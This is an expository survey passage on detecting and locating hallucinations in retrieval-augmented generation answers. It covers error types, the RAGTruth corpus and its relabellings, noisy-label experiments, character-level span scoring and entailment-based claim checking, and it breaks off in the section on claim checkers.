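# Checking AI answers against retrieved documents: how hallucinations are detected and located in retrieval-augmented generation

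## What is compared with what: answers, retrieved passages and the kinds of error

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a chosen collection of documents. A search component finds relevant passages, and the model writes its answer with those passages in its prompt. Organisations use RAG for legal research, medical reference and customer support, where the necessary facts are often in documents that the model never saw in training or that have changed since. RAG reduces errors, but a model can still contradict the passages it receives or add details that appear nowhere in them. Researchers call both failures hallucinations. To detect them, a person or a second program has to compare the answer with the passages.

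Lewis, Perez and colleagues introduced the name in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020). Their system combined "parametric" memory, the knowledge stored in the model's trained weights, with an index of Wikipedia that a separate retriever could search. An operator can update the index by replacing documents, without retraining the model.

### From question to answer, and where errors get in

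A typical system converts the user's question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and searches the collection for passages with similar embeddings. A plain keyword search can do the same job. The system then copies the best matches into the model's prompt beside the question, and the model generates an answer from the whole prompt. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a move from a closed-book setting to an open-book one. A model asked on its own for the year of an obscure court case may produce a plausible but wrong date. With RAG, the system first looks up the case, so the model can copy the date from the prompt.

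Makers of legal research tools have made strong claims based on their use of retrieval. LexisNexis, for example, advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Magesh and colleagues tested its tool and two from Thomson Reuters with more than 200 legal queries. All three gave some answers that contained false statements or wrongly cited a source as support.

Sometimes retrieval is at fault. The collection may lack the answer, or the search may return a passage that is on topic but lacks the needed fact. The model should then decline to answer, but *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that models often gave a wrong answer instead when the passages held too little information. How often a system declines depends greatly on how it is set up. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested several commercial systems with "canary" questions, which the documents could not answer, and some systems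 answered from what they had learned in training far more readily than others.

A second cause is that the model can follow what it learned in training even when the right passage is in the prompt. Magesh and colleagues give a legal example in which a special rule governs the user's case, but the model answers with the general rule because its training data contained far more text about it. Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026), in *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, tried to isolate this effect by running each question three ways: with instructions to use only the passages, with the passages but no such instruction, and with no passages at all. They called the evidence "overridden" when a relevant passage was present and the first run failed but one of the others succeeded. The inference is indirect, since the first run can also fail because the passage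 held only half the answer.

Retrieved passages can also lead a model away from a correct answer. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) took questions that models answered correctly with no documents and supplied misleading passages, which turned some of the correct answers into wrong ones. A check against the passages will pass a wrong answer that faithfully repeats a bad passage, although it should catch an answer that departs from a good one.

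Some errors are misreadings of the retrieved passage. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a corpus of RAG answers with hand-labelled errors, includes an example about ultrasound scans in pregnancy. According to the passage, 3D scans work well between weeks 20 and 32, and the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer recommended weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". Both numbers are in the source, but they belong to a slightly different statement. *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation* (2026), a survey of the field, lists missed nuance and conflicting passages among the remaining problems.

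In systems that retrieve and reason in several rounds, a hallucinated claim from one round can become context for the next, as *SoK* (2026) points out. A later check would then count the model's own text as support for the error, unless it goes back to the original documents.

### The detection task

The inputs are the question *q*, the context *c* (the passages, tables or records in the prompt) and the answer *a*. The task is to find the parts of *a* that *c* does not support. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that brings many detectors under one interface, takes exactly these inputs. A separate, earlier check uses only *q* and *c* to decide whether the context is sufficient to answer the question.

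If the answer is a string of *n* characters, a detector that works at the finest level returns a set *H* of spans, each a pair of positions (*i*, *j*) with 1 ≤ *i* ≤ *j* ≤ *n*. An empty *H* means the detector found nothing wrong. A coarser detector returns only a yes or no for the whole answer, or a score between 0 and 1 that someone converts to a yes or no by choosing a threshold.

The question helps establish what the answer means, since an answer like "Yes, for 14 days" cannot be checked without it, but the question is not evidence. If a user asks why a judge dissented in a case where the judge joined the majority, the question does not support an answer that repeats the false premise. Tasks such as summarisation may have no question.

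A document can support a statement without using the same words. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) defines a hallucinated summary as one with at least one span that the document does not support, but exempts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. Much of the difficulty of detection comes from deciding which inferences are fair.

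### Groundedness is not truth

An answer is grounded, or faithful, when the context supports it. Whether it is true is a separate matter.

A statement can be true but unsupported by its source. In an example from Maynez and colleagues, a BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, and a summarisation model wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election". The election did take place in 2016, but a strict check flags the year because the article never mentions it. A true statement can even contradict its context. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, imagine a document that gives a false location for the 2024 Summer Olympics and a user who asks where the Games took place according to that document. The answer "Paris" is factually correct but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

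In the reverse case, an answer is false but fully grounded in the retrieved page. The BBC technology reporter Thomas Germain described an example to Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory—by hacking AI*. Germain published a page on a personal website that ranked Germain first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, based on an invented contest in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking when asked. A day is far too short for the page to have entered a model's training, so the claim almost certainly came from retrieval through web search. Comparing such an answer with the page cannot expose the error, because the two agree.

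Out-of-date documents can cause the same problem. Magesh and colleagues show LexisNexis's tool applying the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. A system that retrieved only court opinions from before 2022 could give this answer with every sentence supported by the retrieved text.

Checking an answer against the supplied documents is a narrower test than checking whether it is true, but Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *RT4CHART* (discussed below) that in many deployments those documents are the authoritative record. Whether a subscription plan includes priority support, for example, depends on the current policy document, not on what the model may have learned about other plans or earlier years. Anyone can also verify the judgement by reading the passages, whereas judging truth requires an outside authority, which, as Bang and colleagues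 note, can be hard to define and is sometimes controversial.

Researchers disagree about true additions to the source material. Maynez and colleagues accepted them in summaries because good human summarisers also draw on what they know. But more than 90% of the outside information that their annotators found was wrong, although the summaries came from 2020 systems. Niu and colleagues were stricter for RAG and labelled unsupported details as hallucinations even when they might be true, with an extra tag so that users of the corpus could treat them differently. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) also tests support from identified sources, using a two-stage procedure for human annotators. The legal study had a different purpose and counted any false statement as a hallucination, whatever the tool had retrieved, so its results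 do not measure groundedness alone.

### Three labels and two older terms

Checking goes more easily on single statements than on whole answers. Given a claim from the answer, there are three possibilities:

- **Entailed**: if the context is true, the claim is true.
- **Contradicted**: the claim conflicts with something in the context.
- **Baseless**: the context neither supports the claim nor conflicts with it.

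Yu and colleagues count a claim in either of the last two classes as a hallucination, and one such claim is enough to make the whole answer hallucinated. To justify a verdict of entailed or contradicted, a checker can cite the sentence, or combination of sentences, that entails or contradicts the claim. A verdict of baseless depends instead on having searched the entire context and found nothing that does either.

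Much of the literature uses an older pair of terms, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, which Maynez and colleagues used to sort errors by where the information came from. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the document, as when a summary of the Goldsmith article called his rival Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the document, such as the year 2016. In this original sense, the terms are not equivalent to "contradicted" and "baseless".

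The two schemes classify errors on different grounds, so their categories don't line up. Maynez and colleagues class "Khan was a former mayor" as intrinsic because its terms come from the article, but they object only that the article does not confirm it, which makes it baseless. In another summary, the candidate Zac Goldsmith became "Nigel Goldsmith". They class "Nigel" as extrinsic because the name is not in the article, but most checkers would call it a contradiction because the article gives his name as Zac.

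Later authors changed the meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic". In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), intrinsic means that the output contradicts the source, and extrinsic means that the source cannot verify it. These definitions do match the contradicted and baseless labels. Bang and colleagues then redefined extrinsic hallucination as inconsistency with the model's *training data*, and widened intrinsic to cover anything that the input contradicts or fails to support. By that definition, nearly every RAG hallucination is intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) accordingly classifies all of *RAGTruth* as intrinsic, although baseless information is more common there than conflict. The same paper warns that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in definitions. Readers should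 therefore check how a paper defines the two terms before using its numbers.

### A worked example: the free trial

Yu and colleagues illustrate the labels with a customer who asks about the rules for a free trial. The context has four sentences, which amount to this:

- *s*₀: the promotional extension is open to the free-trial plan and closed to paid plans.
- *s*₁: only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity before activation.
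- *s*₂: the trial lasts 14 days.
- *s*₃: eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

The model's answer is a single fluent sentence that contains five claims.

| Claim in the answer | Label | Evidence in the context |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | *s*₁ |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | *s*₁ |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Entailed | *s*₂ |
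| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | Entailed | *s*₀, *s*₁ and *s*₃ together |
| The trial includes priority email support | Baseless | none |

The fourth claim shows why matching single sentences is not enough. *s*₃ gives the length of the extension, *s*₁ defines who is eligible and *s*₀ ties the offer to the free trial, and only the three together entail the claim. The answer also contradicts itself by waiving verification and then reserving the extension for verified users, which a customer could easily miss. The first label depends on how *s*₁ is read. *s*₁ does not specify what new users are eligible *for*, a kind of gap that is common in real policies, and the contradiction is clear only if the restriction covers the whole trial and not just the extension.

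Suppose a support agent sees this answer before it goes out. An answer-level detector might return a score of 0.32, on a scale where low means inconsistent, and the verdict "hallucinated". The agent then knows the answer is unsafe to send, but has to check all five claims against the policy to find out why. An agent in a hurry may discard the two correct claims along with the rest.

A span-level detector would mark the phrases about all users, verification and email support, which greatly narrows the agent's search. But all three would be highlighted the same way, so the agent couldn't tell from the highlighting that two of them reverse a rule while the third concerns something the policy never mentions.

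With evidence attached, the agent can act on each mark. The first two marks come with *s*₁, which the agent can use to correct the answer to specify new users only and a required identity check. The email-support claim comes with no evidence, so the agent can delete it or look for another document that covers it. Some tools fall between these levels and return a verdict for each claim without its exact position in the answer.

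### Four families of detector

Claim checkers split the answer into single statements and search the context for evidence for or against each. Encoder classifiers take the context and the answer together as input and label each word of the answer as supported or unsupported. LLM judges are large language models prompted or trained to assess another model's answer and, in some versions, to mark the faulty spans. Internal-signal methods detect signs of hallucination from a model's hidden states, its attention patterns (how much weight it gives to each earlier word) or the probabilities it assigned to the answer's words.

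Other researchers group the methods differently. Parchiev and colleagues put encoders and LLM judges together as "judges", because both work from text alone, and split the internal signals into trained probes and measures of uncertainty. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also separates uncertainty from internal representations, and groups the remaining methods under prompting. Methods from different families are also combined in practice. For example, the claim checker that Yu and colleagues built uses an LLM judge for every claim. The choice of detector often depends first on access to the model. Text-based methods can check an answer from any model, while most internal-signal methods need a model whose internals the developer can read, either the one that wrote the answer or a stand-in that processes the same text.

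## How hallucinated spans are labelled and how detectors are scored

Researchers score a detector by running it on answers with labelled errors and comparing its marks with the labels. The score therefore depends on who labelled the errors, what rules they followed, and how the researchers turn partial overlaps between marks and labels into a single number.

### The RAGTruth corpus

*RAGTruth* is the usual starting point. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to each of six language models, which produced 17,790 answers. People then looked for errors the models had made in doing the tasks, whereas most earlier collections relied on errors that researchers had provoked or invented.

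The models performed three tasks. For question answering, they received an everyday question from MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, with three retrieved passages and an instruction to answer strictly from them. For data-to-text writing, they received the Yelp record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three customer reviews, and wrote an objective overview of the business. For summarisation, they received a news article. The last two tasks involve no search step, but a checker must still compare the output with its source material, as in question answering.

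| Task | Inputs | Answers | Answers with an error | Labelled spans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 989 | 5,934 | 29.1% | 2,927 |
| Data-to-text writing | 1,033 | 6,198 | 68.6% | 9,290 |
| News summarisation | 943 | 5,658 | 29.8% | 2,072 |
| All | 2,965 | 17,790 | 43.1% | 14,289 |

The annotators had degrees in English, communications or a related field. Each saw the context and all six answers on one page, marked every faulty stretch of text and assigned it to one of four types:

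- Evident conflict, such as a plain factual error. An article said that most of the injured had reached Kathmandu by road, and a summary had them airlifted there.
- Subtle conflict, which shifts the meaning. A reviewer had trouble finding a table because the restaurant was always crowded, and the overview put the restaurant "in a crowded area".
- Evident baseless information. A business record listed takeout, and the overview offered delivery as well.
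- Subtle baseless information, often an inferred detail. A recipe called for onions, and the answer called for "cooked onions".

The distinction between evident and subtle hallucinations is imprecise. For example, one review praised a restaurant's happy hour, and a model added that it ran daily from 4 pm to 7 pm. This addition was labelled "subtle", although the invented hours are as concrete as the invented delivery service. The distinction between conflicts and baseless information matters more to users. Baseless claims far outnumber conflicts in the corpus, especially in question answering.

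The overall error rate was 43.1%, but it varied widely between models. GPT-4 made errors in 406 of its 2,965 answers and Mistral-7B in 1,953. The two OpenAI models produced 7% of the labelled spans. The rest come from Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2, all open models from 2023, so a detector's score on *RAGTruth* mostly measures how well it catches those models' mistakes.

Two annotators labelled every answer independently, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. The two agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans. Two people who each flagged 43.1% of answers at random would agree about half the time, so the agreement on answers is well above chance. To agree on a span, two people must notice the same error and also start and stop marking at the same place. One may mark only a wrong number, and the other the whole phrase around it. Some of a detector's apparent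 errors about location are therefore disagreements that two trained people would also have, although the 78.8% is not a span-F1 and so can't be used as an exact ceiling for detectors.

### Two rules about what counts as an error

Under the first rule, an unsupported detail counts as a hallucination even if it might be true, and it carries the tag "implicit_true". Typical cases are the name of a local police officer that the article never gave, or a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards. The rule has two practical reasons. Models often get such details wrong, partly because what they learned in training goes out of date, and developers of RAG systems usually tell them not to add facts without a source. The tag covers 13.5% of all labelled spans, but between 25% and 37% of those in question answering, depending on the model. Accepting plausible additions would therefore noticeably lower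 the error rate for question answering.

The second rule covers fields in the Yelp records, such as Wi-Fi or outdoor seating, that contain "null", meaning that no value is recorded. Models often treated null as "no" and wrote, for example, that a bar had no Wi-Fi. Because other fields in the same records contain an explicit "false" or "no", Niu and colleagues took null to mean "unknown". They labelled these denials as evident baseless information and tagged them "due_to_null".

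The convention for labelling null fields affects comparisons between models. In data-to-text writing, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 have similar numbers of labelled spans, 354 and 384. But 209 of GPT-4's spans come from null fields, against 69 of GPT-3.5's. Without those, GPT-4 has 145 spans, fewer than half of GPT-3.5's 315. The convention also affects detectors. In their prompt for LLM judges, Niu and colleagues explained that null means unknown. A detector that isn't given this rule will miss these spans, even if it is otherwise accurate.

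Both tags apply to individual spans, so users of the corpus can drop those with either tag and recompute the results. Together, the tags cover up to a quarter of all labels.

### Errors that the annotators missed

Blue Guardrails' RAGTruth++ (*ragtruth-plus-plus*) is a second labelling of 408 *RAGTruth* answers from question answering and summarisation. Two annotators reviewed the answers independently, and Yu and colleagues report that the number of labelled spans rose from 86 to 865, or from about one for every five answers to about two per answer.

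This subset may be an extreme case, because a tenfold rise is easier to reach from a low starting density. Across the whole corpus, the same two tasks average 0.43 labelled spans per answer, twice the original density in these 408 answers.

Yu and colleagues then re-examined almost the whole test portion of *RAGTruth*, 2,675 answers from all three tasks, and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. An LLM judged every answer, and the researchers kept the original label if it matched the LLM's judgement. The two differed for 1,546 answers (58%). Two of the researchers reviewed each of these independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. Fewer than 0.5% of the reviewed answers stayed in dispute.

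The new labels mark 1.68 times as many answers as hallucinated and 3.1 times as many spans. The reviewers found at least one error in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. These figures imply that the share of answers labelled as having an error rose from a little over a third to about 60%.

Some of the added spans are plain oversights. In one source, 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe", and the model changed it to the more familiar "John Doe". Numerical and logical slips make up 25% of the 3,540 added spans, and interference from the model's prior knowledge accounts for another 8%.

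Other additions look more like the result of a stricter standard. The largest group, at 39%, is unsupported generalisations. For example, one answer described a country as a "common route" into another, while the source described it as the easiest place from which to enter. Another 18% are inferences stated as fact. One answer presented an article's tentative discussion of who could sue for defamation as a settled legal conclusion. The original annotators may have accepted some of these sentences as fair inferences. The 3.1-fold increase therefore reflects both missed errors and a stricter standard, and the published counts don't show how much each contributed.

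The protocol may also be biased, because an LLM's output determined which cases people reviewed again. If the original annotators and the LLM both missed an error, nobody reviewed that answer again. Yu and colleagues checked a random 70 of the 1,129 matched cases and found over 98% correct, which means at most one error. This is reassuring, but the sample is small. If 5% of the matched cases were wrong, a sample of that size would still contain at most one error about one time in eight.

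The new labels may also favour detectors that resemble the LLM used to audit the original ones. Errors that an LLM notices could be added to the labels, but errors that only a person would notice were included only if the original annotators had already found them. Yu and colleagues used RAGTruth-Enhance to compare their own LLM-based claim checker with its competitors. People made the final decision on every changed label, which limits the effect. RAGTruth++ does not have this weakness, but it is much smaller and has no data-to-text answers.

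### What missing labels do to a score

When a detector marks a real error that nobody labelled, the scoring program counts it as a false alarm. If a share *p* of the text a detector marks is wrong, and the labels cover a share *c* of that wrong text, the measured precision is *c* × *p* instead of *p*.

Missing labels can greatly lower a detector's measured score. Suppose that RAGTruth-Enhance is complete, that it keeps all the original labels and that spans have similar lengths. The original labels then cover one in every 3.1 errors. Scored against them, a detector that marked every error and nothing else would have a precision of only 0.32 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.49.

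Incomplete labels can also make recall too high, because recall counts only the labelled errors. If the first annotators tended to catch the easy errors, a detector that catches the same ones looks more thorough than it is. A detector that misses the same errors as the annotators can therefore rank above a more careful one.

The same gaps affect training, because every unlabelled error among the thousands of answers in *RAGTruth* is an example of wrong text presented as correct. A detector trained on them is likely to mark few spans but to be right about most of those it marks. LettuceDetect, an encoder trained on the original labels, fits this pattern. On RAGTruth++, Yu and colleagues measured its span precision at 91.2% and its recall at 13.5%. This doesn't prove that the labels caused the low recall, since a detector can mark few spans for other reasons.

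Some developers now allow for mistakes in the labels. *SOPO* (Dong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model to mark spans, with a second model giving it hints over several attempts. The attempts stop once the span-F1 passes 0.6, so that the small model does not learn to reproduce the labels' mistakes.

### TRIVIA+ and the effect of noisy labels

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them deliberately. They first built a benchmark, TRIVIA+, with 3,224 answers from three language models to questions from five existing datasets. Its contexts average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, compared with an average of 1,300 for question answering in *RAGTruth*.

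Long contexts are hard to annotate because annotators may have to search many pages for one sentence. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and when two of them agreed, they were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected several votes on each sentence. In the first round, which covered a third of the data, two people labelled each sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark that makes no claim relevant to the question). If they disagreed, two more people voted, and if there was still no clear majority, another two voted. For the rest of the data, Chen and colleagues removed the least reliable annotators and collected three votes per sentence.

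Even so, agreement was modest, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.46 (0 means annotators agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they always agree). Chen and colleagues gave each answer the strictest label of any of its sentences, so a single unsupported sentence makes the answer unfaithful. By this rule, 1,123 answers, or 35%, are unfaithful. This share is a poor estimate of how often models hallucinate in general, because the researchers picked questions on which one model's answer had few words in common with the reference answer. TRIVIA+ also has no labels finer than a sentence, so it cannot be used to test whether a detector finds the exact words at fault.

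Its main contribution here is four extra sets of labels with known faults. One consists of verdicts from an LLM, which match the human labels 74.9% of the time. Each of the other three has about 15% wrong labels. In the first of these, the researchers picked annotators and used their labels wherever they had dissented from the majority. In the second, they used dissenting labels from any annotator, and in the third they flipped labels at random. They then scored the same detectors against every set. Two of them show the pattern, an LLM judge with three examples in its prompt and a version of Mistral-7B fine-tuned on clean labels:

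| Labels used for scoring | F1 of the LLM judge | F1 of the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Verdicts from an LLM | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissent from selected annotators | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissent from any annotator | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The LLM's verdicts came from the same basic prompt that the judge used, minus the three examples, so the judge's F1 of 0.929 against them mostly shows that the two make the same mistakes. The fine-tuned model gains much less from being scored against these verdicts. Anyone who compares an LLM judge with another kind of detector on labels from an LLM will overrate the judge. RAGTruth-Enhance also favours LLM judges, but much less, because people reviewed every disputed label.

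Wrong labels in training did less damage. The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643, depending on the type of noise. The LLM judge's score hardly changed, since it uses only three examples from the labelled data. Label errors in *RAGTruth* may harm training more than this experiment suggests, because most of them mark hallucinated text as correct and few opposite errors balance them.

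### Inserting errors into correct answers

Another approach is to start from a correct answer and change part of it. A program makes the change and records exactly which characters are wrong, so nobody has to search for errors. Kovács, He and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Document Grounding* to create 74,285 examples, half of them with errors. The largest groups come from Wikipedia articles (25,238), software code (18,524) and the README files that introduce software projects (13,803). The others come from developer tool output and research papers.

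The procedure for one example goes as follows:

1. The researchers obtain a correct answer. For code, it is the fix that a project's developers actually adopted. For the other sources, an LLM writes an answer from the supplied evidence.
2. A second prompt asks an LLM for one or two small replacements that introduce a particular type of error. The LLM returns each as a pair, the original words and the false ones.
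3. A program makes the replacement and records the start and end of the false words.
4. The program discards the example if the original words occur more than once in the answer, if the replacement changes nothing or too much, or if a supposedly invented name already appears in the evidence.

About half of the attempts on code pass these checks. The remaining labels are very narrow. When the edit turns a real function name into the non-existent `torch.cuda.set_active_device(gpu)`, the label covers only `set_active_device`, not the correct text around it. A human annotator might well have marked the whole line.

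For code, Kovács and colleagues also changed the definition of an error. They check the answer against the user's request as well as the context, because a new function can be valid and still do something nobody asked for. A correct answer may also call a function from another file or an outside library, and a checker given only part of the project can't distinguish a real function from an invented one, so they looked up the definitions and added them to the context.

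Exact boundaries do not guarantee correct labels. Kovács and colleagues reviewed the 2,038 code examples in their test set, using an LLM to flag doubtful cases and then deciding those cases themselves. They tightened 235 boundaries, deleted 23 invalid spans, found no errors in 5 answers that had been labelled faulty, and removed 23 examples entirely. The test examples from other sources were only checked automatically. An LLM also wrote the "correct" answers in those sources, and any errors it introduced while writing them are unlabelled.

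Inserted errors may not resemble the ones that models make by themselves, and Chen and colleagues have some evidence that they are easier to find. They fine-tuned the same model on several benchmarks, including HaluEval, for which GPT-3.5 had written wrong answers on request. The model reached an F1 of 99.6% on HaluEval, but 67.1% on question answering in *RAGTruth* and 66.3% on TRIVIA+. Some of the gap has other causes, because HaluEval has very short contexts and half of its answers are wrong, which by itself makes a high F1 easier to reach.

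HaluEval's errors are also whole answers written to be wrong, while Kovács and colleagues change only a few words, which should leave fewer signs that the error was planted. Their best detector still scores higher on these edited answers, with a span-F1 of 0.866 on README files and 0.817 on Wikipedia, but 0.574 on *RAGTruth*. The type of error probably contributes to the gap. Names, numbers and versions are easy to swap, but the overgeneralisations and overconfident inferences that dominate the additions in RAGTruth-Enhance are harder to produce by replacing words. Kovács and colleagues warn that their benchmark does not measure how common hallucinations are in real use, since they set the rate at one half.

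Cost is the main reason to accept these compromises, and it matters even more outside English. In *When Models Lie, We Learn*, Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025) introduced PsiloQA, a dataset of Wikipedia questions and answers in 14 languages with span-level labels. They describe it as far cheaper to make than human-annotated datasets. Fine-tuned encoders did best on it, and what they learned transferred between languages and to other benchmarks. Kovács and colleagues trained on PsiloQA, *RAGTruth* and their own examples, and all of the multilingual data came from PsiloQA.

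### How to score a span

The usual scores count characters. Number the characters of an answer from first to last. Let *G* be the set of positions inside the labelled spans and *D* the set of positions that the detector marks. *G* ∩ *D* contains the positions in both sets, *G* ∪ *D* contains those in at least one, and vertical bars stand for the number of positions in a set. Then:

- precision = |*G* ∩ *D*| / |*D*|
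- recall = |*G* ∩ *D*| / |*G*|
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2|*G* ∩ *D*| / (|*G*| + |*D*|)
- intersection over union (IoU) = |*G* ∩ *D*| / |*G* ∪ *D*|

For a single answer, F1 and IoU can each be calculated from the other, because F1 = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU). IoU is lower than F1 unless both are 0 or 1.

The ultrasound example from *RAGTruth*, in which the model gave the weeks for good pictures as the weeks for the best ones, shows how these scores behave. The model's answer advises the reader to "schedule the appointment between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures". The annotators marked everything from "between" to "pictures", a span of 58 characters. Suppose that one detector marks only the numbers, a second marks only the word "best", and a third marks the whole sentence from its opening words, "For 3D ultrasounds", as far as "pictures":

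| Text marked | Characters | Shared with label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "20 and 32 weeks" | 15 | 15 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| "best" | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| The whole sentence | 103 | 58 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The least selective detector scores much higher than the others. Yet the first detector marks the numbers that the reader needs to check, and the second detector's choice is also reasonable, since changing "best" to "good" would make the sentence correct. The error lies in the combination of the numbers with "best", and no rule of grammar or logic determines which part to mark. A low span-F1 alone therefore doesn't show whether a detector missed the error or found it but drew a different boundary.

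F1 is especially sensitive to small marking errors when a labelled span has only a few words. Dong and colleagues point out that marking one token (a word or part of a word) too many or too few can then cut the score from 1.0 to 0.2. Narrow labels like those of Kovács and colleagues make such short spans more common.

Researchers also derive an answer-level score from the spans. They count an answer as flagged if the detector marks anything in it, and as hallucinated if it contains any labelled span. Span boundaries don't affect this score, but a detector gets full credit for a faulty answer even if it marks the wrong sentence. The best detector from Kovács and colleagues scores 0.921 by this measure on their full test set and 0.689 in span-F1.

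### From one answer to a whole test set

A test set has thousands of answers, and there are two common ways to combine them. Pooled scoring, also called micro-averaging, adds up the characters first. For each answer *s*, with labelled positions *G*ₛ and marked positions *D*ₛ, the program counts the correctly marked characters, the wrongly marked ones and the missed ones, and sums each over all answers:

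- TP = Σ |*G*ₛ ∩ *D*ₛ|
- FP = Σ |*D*ₛ \ *G*ₛ|
- FN = Σ |*G*ₛ \ *D*ₛ|

*D*ₛ \ *G*ₛ means the positions in *D*ₛ that are not in *G*ₛ. Precision is TP / (TP + FP), recall is TP / (TP + FN), and F1 is their harmonic mean. Per-answer averaging instead computes a score for each answer and takes the mean.

Pooled and per-answer scores can differ greatly. For example, one answer might contain an invented passage of 200 characters and another a wrong date of 10 characters. A detector that marks the passage exactly but misses the date has a pooled F1 of 0.98, because it found 200 of the 210 wrong characters. Its per-answer average is 0.5. The per-answer average is more informative for a reader who relies on the date, although it gives a trivial slip as much weight as a long fabrication.

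If an answer has no labelled errors and the detector marks nothing, precision and recall are both 0 divided by 0. In pooled scoring, such an answer adds nothing to any of the three sums. A false alarm adds to FP, so a detector is penalised for marking clean text but not rewarded for leaving it unmarked. Per-answer scoring needs a chosen value for this case. Dong and colleagues, who use the score as a training reward, set it to 1 when the sets of labelled and detected spans are both empty, and to 0 when only one is.

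The choice matters because many answers are clean. In the full *RAGTruth* corpus, 57% of answers have no labelled error, so a detector that never marks anything would get a per-answer average of 0.57 if each unmarked clean answer scores 1. Its pooled F1 would be 0. A per-answer average is therefore hard to interpret without the rule used for clean answers.

Results on PsiloQA show the same gap. The detector of Kovács and colleagues has a span-F1 of 0.732, which the conversion formula would turn into an IoU of 0.58 if both scores came from the same pooled counts. The mean IoU they report over the 14 languages is 0.689. Both numbers are correct, but comparing one paper's F1 with another's mean IoU is not very informative.

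Averages over tasks raise the same issue again, and they led Dong and colleagues to recalculate a competitor's results. RL4HS, an earlier detector that its developers also trained by reinforcement learning, came with an overall score that was the plain mean of its F1 on the three *RAGTruth* tasks. Most other papers pool the characters from all three. The two methods weight the tasks very differently, because data-to-text writing supplies 65% of the labelled spans in the corpus. A pooled score on *RAGTruth* is to a large extent a score for descriptions of restaurants and bars. The developers of RL4HS had also tested on 875 question-answering examples, where the official test set has 900. (RAGTruth-Enhance, with 2,675 answers, is also 25 short of the official 2,700.)

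Dong and colleagues calculated RL4HS's true positives (TP), false negatives (FN) and false positives (FP) from its published precision and recall on each task, without running it again. The length of the labelled text in a task, |*G*|, is public, so TP = recall × |*G*|, FN = |*G*| − TP, and FP = TP × (1 / precision − 1). They scaled the question-answering labels by 875/900, which assumes that the 25 absent answers were typical, and then pooled the three tasks.

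The recalculation did not lower RL4HS's scores. Its smaller version has a mean of 55.9 over the three tasks and a pooled score of 56.9, while its larger version scores 58.3 on both measures. The larger version of LettuceDetect is two points behind the larger RL4HS on the mean, at 56.3, but slightly ahead on the pooled score, at 58.9. Dong and colleagues' own model comes first on both, with a mean of 61.9 and a pooled score of 63.3.

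## Checking an answer claim by claim

Claim checkers build on natural language inference, also called textual entailment, a task studied long before RAG. A model receives two texts, a *premise* and a *hypothesis*, and estimates whether the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. To check a RAG answer, a developer supplies the retrieved context as the premise and a statement from the answer as the hypothesis.

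### What an entailment model returns

An entailment model usually outputs three probabilities that add up to 1, one each for the premise entailing the hypothesis, contradicting it, and doing neither. For the premise "The free trial lasts 14 days" and the hypothesis "The trial lasts two weeks", a good model might return 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. The three outcomes match the labels entailed, contradicted and baseless.

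Many checkers keep only the entailment probability and accept a claim if it exceeds a threshold, often 0.5. This doesn't distinguish contradicted claims from baseless ones, since both can score low. Yang and Huang (2026), in *Logic Matters in Lightweight Hallucination Classification for RAG System*, use the premise "I am a dog" as an example. The hypothesis "I am a cat" scores 0.023 and "You are a cat" scores 0.022, although only the first conflicts with the premise.

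Long contexts are harder. Small entailment models accept only a limited amount of text, so developers often cut the context into pieces *D*₁, *D*₂ and so on, compare the claim *c* with each piece, and keep the highest score:

support(*c*) = maxⱼ *M*(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

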